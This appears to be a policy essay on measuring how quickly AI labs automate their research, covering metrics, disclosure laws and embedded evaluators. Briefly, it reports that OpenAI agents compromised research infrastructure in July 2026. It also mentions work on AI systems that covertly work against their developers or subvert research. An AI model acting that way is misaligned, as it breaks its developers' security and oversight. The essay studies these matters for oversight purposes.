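| Taking agents away from staff | Little slowdown | Clear slowdown | Research almost stops | Disclosure |

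The time from idea to confirmed result would be the most useful of these, because it includes every stage at which a project can be delayed. It is also hard to measure, because a lab would need to record when somebody first proposed each idea, including the ones that failed. If agents help staff abandon bad ideas in two days instead of two weeks, the lab speeds up even if its successful projects take as long as before.

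A short wait at review is weaker evidence, because waits are also short when reviewers approve code without reading it. To help detect this, Chan and colleagues propose that a company sample the work that AI produced, record what sort of review it had, and track how many defects turned up later and how long they took to find. If waiting times fell and more defects turned up after release, the speed probably came from careless review.

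Headcount is informative mainly if it falls. If a lab dismissed most of its researchers and its models kept improving quickly, that would be strong evidence against the human-pace hypothesis. But continued hiring would not count much against the near-frictionless hypothesis. As Chan and colleagues explain, people may become more valuable just before full automation because each of them directs more AI work, so a lab might keep hiring until late in the process.

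Weekends help to distinguish steering from near-frictionless research. Suppose an experiment takes 16 hours and each new one depends on the last result. In the 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a lab whose agents choose the next experiment could finish four rounds, while a lab that needs a person to choose would finish one and wait. The measure has to be the number of new rounds rather than chip use, because human teams have always left long jobs running over the weekend.

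### When OpenAI restricted its own models

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to interrupt some of its research, and it published how its use of compute changed. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Most of the experiments on Astra-class models that still ran between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures.

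On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as many chips as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

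Staff evidently had other experiments ready to run. This suggests that chips were scarcer than ideas, since a lab short of ideas would have left some chips idle. It is modest evidence against near-frictionless research. But agents may have helped produce those waiting experiments, so it does little to show whether people or AI were setting the pace.

The episode is a poor test of speed for other reasons. OpenAI's figures show how it allocated its chips but don't measure how much its researchers learned from them. They cover reinforcement learning and leave out any help staff got from agents on other work. The pause also lasted only two weeks. At OpenAI's reported rate of 16.4 points a year on its capabilities index, that is about 0.6 points of progress, too little to notice among a handful of models.

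A better test would take the best agents away from randomly chosen teams for a month, without changing their access to chips, and compare their results with those of other teams. OpenAI's restrictions affected many teams at once, so there was no such comparison. Staff would probably resist, as METR's developers did.

### What labs could measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research. Many are about whether people can still oversee it, but these six also bear on its speed.

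| Metric | How feasible to collect | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Does not separate the causes of a gain |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Low | Subjective answers |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent is not output |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
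| Share of compute going to each activity | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort activities differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |

The first comes closest to measuring acceleration. Suppose a lab needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score last year and needs 33 this year, a threefold gain. If it needs 5.5 next year, the gain has doubled to sixfold. An outsider could conclude that the lab's methods were improving faster, without knowing whether people or AI caused the change.

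Even this metric depends on the scale of the lab's tests. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient when researchers used 30 times as much compute. A lab that reported only small tests could therefore miss most of an improvement. The metric also measures how little compute a lab needs to reach an old standard, and a lab might greatly reduce that amount without raising its best score.

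Spending figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a lab spends $900 million on compute and $100 million on staff, compute is 90% of the total. If it then doubles its compute to train a larger model, the share rises to about 95% without any automation. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the compute is used. If the company's internal agents use a growing amount relative to outside customers, automation is a likelier explanation for the rising share than business growth.

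Chan and colleagues admit that most of these figures would show automation only after it had happened. Small changes in the figures might also correspond to large changes in the pace of progress. By Amdahl's law, a rise from 90% to 95% in the share of calendar time that agents speed up would double a lab's maximum speed, yet it would look minor in a company's quarterly figures.

### Why better data may not settle the argument

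CSET argues for collecting such indicators but doubts that they will end the dispute. Its report came out of a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants agreed that AI research might accelerate dramatically inside a company with few visible effects outside it, and that benchmarks alone would not give enough warning.

CSET rates three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible: the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers inside the labs. It also considers the gap between a company's internal and released models easy to collect data on. It suggests comparing how much compute a lab uses for experiments that people designed with how much it uses for experiments that AI designed, which would show how far managers trust an agent's judgement.

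CSET found that both camps could explain away almost any result. A sceptic who expects slow progress might point to AI's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard, and an optimist about automation would reply that better software will soon fix that. The optimist might point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, and the sceptic would answer that those were the easy ones. CSET concludes that data may not show in advance whether progress will explode or level off.

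That warning applies less to how fast a lab moves now. Nobody can yet observe whether the next bottleneck will be overcome, but a lab can count the results it confirmed last month. An outsider who accepts no such count as evidence of speed is no longer making a claim about the lab's current speed.

In the last step of his method, Heuer wants analysts to say in advance what would change their minds, because this makes it harder to rationalise the evidence when it arrives. Someone who thinks labs work at a human pace might agree to give up that view if compute efficiency improved twice as fast for four consecutive quarters. Someone who thinks their research is nearly frictionless might do the same if results kept dropping off whenever staff took a holiday. To check whether these conditions had been met, both would need figures that the labs mostly do not publish.

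### Required reporting

CSET says companies release so little because they have little incentive to pay for collecting the data, some of the data is sensitive, and they may prefer to publish what helps them attract investment. It found that neither California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, nor the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI did much to get companies to disclose these indicators. Chan and colleagues note that the Californian law requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company could do that without revealing how fast its research is going.

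Chan and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, with the data possibly published only as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with the distribution of compute, compute's share of spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research. CSET describes a similar arrangement in which governments would receive detailed figures and the public more general ones. It also lists legal protection for employees who disclose alarming but lawful activity.

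In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI also supported requiring companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Nobody has yet turned these proposals into a legal duty to report research speed.

A strict reporting duty might also reduce what governments learn. Workshop participants with government experience told CSET that companies were already fairly willing to share information informally. If the law specified what they had to report, their lawyers might review every disclosure and remove anything not required. The list of requirements could also go out of date, as a 2024 rule about lines of code probably would have by now. CSET therefore suggests that governments also use informal requests, invited testimony and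 voluntary partnerships.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The other route is to give outsiders access to the labs. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord later that month also agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards that promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

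OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement lacks the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

Mowshowitz was more impressed that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measuring it doesn't require a benchmark of tasks with right answers, so it is a useful check on indices built from such benchmarks. But the data could show faster research only alongside the compute used for each model, because a larger training run also lowers perplexity.

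Most embedded evaluators look for danger rather than measure speed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, deals with AI systems that covertly work against their developers. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims a company has made about safety. The same approach would suit claims about pace. METR did something similar when it checked Anthropic's August statement about its speed-up against private numbers.

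Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Timing matters for judging pace too, because an evaluator who sees only the finished product misses the months in which an internal model was speeding up work on the next one.

How much these arrangements reveal depends on terms that are not yet settled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that companies still have considerable control over which risks evaluators investigate and what they publish. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with.

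Evaluators also need staff to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, evaluators who hear fewer complaints from staff after such firings can't assume that there are fewer problems.

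### Secrecy, rivals and gaming

Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this evidence. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as one of their most sensitive metrics. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training. McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap is also reasonable.

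But a roadmap would have to explain what caused a speed-up, and outsiders can learn its size without knowing the causes. Learning that compute efficiency improved fivefold instead of threefold would not show a competitor how to do the same. It might still encourage the competitor to invest more in agents, since it shows the gain is possible, but companies already advertise their agents' abilities to customers and investors. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing training methods than against publishing rates of improvement.

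Industry-wide totals would protect individual companies but hide the differences between them. If three labs had sped up 1.2, 1.2 and 3 times, the average would be 1.8, and nobody outside could tell that one lab had sped up far more than the others. With only two companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and work out the other's. Confidential reports to a government avoid both problems, but the public then has to trust the officials who read them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, which at least lets readers see where they are relying on trust.

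Once a figure is published, labs may also try to influence it. A lab that wants to look fast can have agents write longer code or start small projects that AI can lead, while one that wants to look safe can classify the same work as human work. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They want outside groups to corroborate the results or collect the data themselves with standard methods.

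The problem gets worse once a figure triggers a penalty. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tied the automation metrics it publishes to any limit on its work. In a survey they describe, many of the 25 AI researchers doubted that anyone could define a good red line for automated research. One researcher said that the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the risk behind it. Bodkin and colleagues' answer is to audit what staff understand, which would be harder to fake than a percentage but would not measure speed.

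Heuer recommends noting how easily someone could fake each item in the grid and whether they would want to. A company preparing to sell shares may want to look fast to investors, who reward speed, but not to regulators, who may punish it. A claim of rapid progress therefore deserves less weight in a recruitment post than in a risk report that could oblige the company to pay for new safeguards. Tests that the lab has never seen and accounting records are harder to manipulate than surveys or counts of code. Evaluators with access could run such tests on a lab's internal models of known date, while outsiders can test only the models that the lab releases.
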